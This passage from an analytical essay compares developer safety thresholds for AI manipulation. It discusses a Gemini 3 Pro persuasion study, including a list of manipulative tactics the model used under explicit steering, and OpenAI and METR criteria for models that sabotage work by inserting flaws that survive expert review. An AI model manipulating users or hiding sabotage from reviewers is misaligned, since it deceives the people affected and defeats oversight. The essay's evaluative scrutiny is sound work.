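Finance was the only subject in which participants committed money more readily. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details of the funds. If so, some of the effect was ordinary learning, which a helpful tutor with no hidden goal might also have produced. In health, the model's built-in safeguards may have kept it close to its instructions. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects.

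The petition result is weaker evidence about behaviour than it appears. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched the participant's final opinion, then counted signatures on petitions that supported the model's goal. A model that persuaded more people would therefore get more signatures even if it made no one more willing to sign a petition they agreed with. The researchers offered and counted donations the same way, but still found no significant difference.

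A finding of "no difference" also does not rule out small effects. Each group had about 1,100 people per subject, which by the standard formula is enough to detect a gap of roughly six percentage points when about half of the participants say yes. A smaller increase in donations could easily have gone undetected, though it might matter in a population of millions.

Akbulut and colleagues express each effect as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in a chat group divided by the odds in the card group. This makes different outcomes easier to compare but can mislead anyone estimating harm. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that a model raised the share of people who gave away money from 20% to 33%, an increase of about 13 percentage points, or from 1% to 2%, an increase of about one point. A threshold for severe harm would have to specify the number of additional people affected as well as the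 ratio.

Participants in the three countries also responded differently on every outcome in every subject. Of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 were significant. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments, both in principle and with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. An evaluator who measured only opinions would have ranked the countries in the wrong order for behaviour. However, these tests pooled the experimental groups, so they don't show that Gemini's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

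### More manipulation did not reliably bring more success

DeepMind's CCL concerns manipulative ability, so Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model tried to manipulate people. They looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostility towards another group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
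- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

Another language model did the counting, after the researchers had checked its judgement against human ratings of 499 messages.

With explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% under the non-explicit prompt, which did not include a request for manipulation. Despite this gap, the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes. Explicit steering was more successful on one belief measure in finance and another in health, where the researchers did not count tactics.

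Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked another group or made them doubt their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped a little.

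The policy results are a problem for the CCL. If a model that avoids deception is about as effective as one that manipulates, most of the effect probably comes from ordinary argument. The outcome measures can't distinguish argument from manipulation, so Akbulut and colleagues call what they measure "persuasive efficacy". A highly persuasive but honest model could therefore score very well on DeepMind's tests without having the "manipulative capabilities" that the CCL's definition requires.

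An evaluator could try to isolate the effect of manipulation by subtracting the effect of the non-explicit prompt from the effect of explicit steering, which would leave what the manipulative instructions added. For Gemini 3 Pro, this difference would be close to zero on policy questions and above zero for flipped beliefs about health. The estimate would be somewhat too low because the model used some manipulative tactics under both prompts.

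### From an experiment to a verdict

DeepMind had already published some of these results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a separate safety report that applied its framework to the model. To reach a verdict from such results, DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each CCL, intended to give warning before a model reaches the CCL itself. When a model reaches this threshold, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL, with help from outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response. A model that has reached a misuse CCL needs safeguards and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before public release.

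If DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable, since an alert that triggers too early is of little use. But DeepMind does not state the alert threshold for manipulation in its framework, so readers can't tell how close a given score is to the threshold or whether DeepMind has moved it.

The study produced 24 comparisons with the cards, from four outcomes in three subjects under two prompts. A threshold based on these comparisons needs a rule for how many a model must win. The rules below are hypothetical, but each is a plausible reading of the CCL's wording about changing beliefs and behaviour.

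| Possible rule | Would Gemini 3 Pro meet it? |
|---|---|
| It changes beliefs more than the cards in at least one subject | Yes |
| It changes both beliefs and the use of money in at least one subject | Yes, in finance |
| It changes both beliefs and some kind of behaviour in every subject | No, because behaviour did not change in health |
| It does better with explicit steering than with the non-explicit prompt in every subject | No, because the prompts were equally effective on policy |

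Meeting one of these rules would not settle whether a model had reached the CCL, because none of them addresses severe harm. The rules do show that under DeepMind's definition, as with OpenAI's word "comparable", an evaluator can change the result by choosing a rule after seeing the data.

Akbulut and colleagues also did not test speech or video, manipulation aimed at especially vulnerable people, or chatbots that act as companions or romantic partners. These are some of the cases that matter most, and results from a few exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot are a poor guide to them.

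### OpenAI's governance framework

The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Code describes manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" and includes attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. A model that could mislead one finance minister might be dangerous even if its average effect on the public was small. A trial with thousands of ordinary participants would not reveal this danger.

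OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Code and California's law, so the document covers manipulation, which the company had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. It also sets a much lower bar for harm, defining systemic risk to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Fraud or a bank run could cause $1 billion of damage far more easily than the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework, but a slow campaign to change public opinion may not count as a single incident.

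OpenAI divides cyber offence, weapons and loss of control into three tiers each. For manipulation, it warns in almost the same words as DeepMind that "this risk tier" may change, but it does not define the tier. Uncertainty alone can't explain the omission, because OpenAI still defines its loss-of-control tiers while calling most of them exploratory. The public document is a summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code, so the full version may contain more.

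OpenAI's stated reason is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. Monitoring suits influence operations like those of October 2026 better than it suits a chatbot that manipulates its own users. Such a chatbot might affect many people before the developer noticed, and without a tier in place, no test result would require OpenAI to delay the release.

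### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The announcement listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, reproduces the document's changelog. The entry for 2 March 2026 reads in part: "Introduced nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation." The June and July entries describe changes to other tiers and do not mention manipulation.

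DeepMind also calls the research in this area "nascent", and OpenAI says its approach is exploratory because of the risk's "nascency". Anthropic has nevertheless gone a step further than OpenAI by adopting tiers. The tiers' history is hard to follow because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document from its portal. As Zhu points out, readers can see what the company says it changed but cannot check it.

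This matters more for an exploratory threshold than for a settled one, because the developer has said it expects to rewrite the exploratory one. Zhu compared successive versions of several developers' frameworks and found that 64% of the important changes did not appear clearly in the developer's account of the revision. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment.

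One of them concerned a threshold that, like DeepMind's, used no human comparison. Elon Musk's company xAI had promised to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with access to the model could have checked this number, but in June 2026 xAI replaced the threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published explanation. This case shows that a company can easily drop a fixed score, particularly when nobody has shown that models below it are safe and models above it are not.

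Anthropic, like OpenAI, deals with manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. In July 2026, Anthropic described its older, voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as reflecting what it believes best practice should be. That policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not manipulation. Of the three companies, only DeepMind has a manipulation threshold in its main safety framework. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic included the risk because the law or the Code called for it, and would not have set a threshold for it on their own.

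### METR's empty tier

Developers looking for a model to copy will find little help. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, advises that "a measurable risk tier should be defined" for manipulation but leaves the space after "Risk tier" blank. METR revised the template between August and November 2025 without filling it in. The blank doesn't prove that a good tier is impossible, since METR does not present the document as an ideal framework, but METR did write tiers for the other main risks.

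The template does list safeguards for the undefined tier. It says developers should avoid training a model to influence opinions secretly, publish the instructions they give it, and work with social media companies and others who might put it in front of a large audience. In November, METR added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. A developer could adopt all of these measures without waiting to learn how manipulative its model is. That makes them practical for a risk nobody can yet grade, but the template doesn't indicate when they would stop being enough.

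In August, METR also suggested Anthropic's 2024 study of model-written arguments and an experiment with AI-generated propaganda as examples of how to test for manipulation. Both compare a model's writing with human writing, so a developer who followed these suggestions would again face the problems of choosing a human comparator.

### Where human comparison survives

Developers still measure models against people for AI research and loss of control. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the High threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that helps the company's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. In its governance framework, OpenAI defines its three loss-of-control tiers by comparing models with an expert human. A first-tier model falls short of the expert on complex tasks, a second-tier model is "broadly equivalent", and a third-tier model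 is "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects.

Google DeepMind has a similar level for AI research. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion levels had no cost condition.

Human comparison suits AI research better than persuasion, mainly because in AI research, matching the human is itself the source of the risk. If a model can do an engineer's job, a company can run thousands of copies and speed up its research, and that acceleration is the danger. A model that matches a canvasser still needs voters who are willing to talk to it, and an opposing campaign may have the same model.

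The work is also easier to check, because an evaluator can see whether a program runs or whether a training method produces a better model. The evaluator can give a person and a model the same task and count the hours the person needs. Persuasion has no such fixed task, because its difficulty depends on who is listening and what they already believe.

OpenAI and DeepMind also employ research engineers, so they can compare a model with people whose cost and output they know. Neither employs a country-wide change agent. Both companies also have strong reasons to get the best performance out of their models on AI research. DeepMind does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. A persuasion evaluator can't make the same assumption, because a political party or a fraud ring may work much harder than the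 developer to make a model persuasive.

For loss of control, human experts are relevant for another reason: they review a model's work and are one of the main defences against sabotage. One of OpenAI's signs of the second tier is that a model can insert flaws that "survive expert review". This compares the model with the people who are supposed to catch it, and an evaluator can test it by having experts review work in which the model has inserted flaws.

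These thresholds also have weaknesses. "Mid-career" and "expert" cover a wide range of ability, and the thresholds can change quickly. In August 2025, METR's example tier for AI research required a model to complete, half the time, projects that take an expert eight hours. By November, METR had raised the figure to 40 hours. But because the threshold is expressed as a number, readers can see that it is now five times as high, whereas nobody could compare two definitions of a country-wide change agent in this way.

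Persuasion still appears in some of these comparisons. In November 2025, METR listed several signs that a model might be able to sabotage an AI company from within, and it appears to treat any one of them as sufficient. One sign is "extreme and/or superhuman capabilities" in a narrow field such as cybersecurity or persuasion. In the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading models were more persuasive in text than champion debaters. Read literally, METR's criterion would already place those models in the sabotage tier, but changing a stranger's mind about a British policy is weak evidence that a model could persuade an engineer to switch off a security system.
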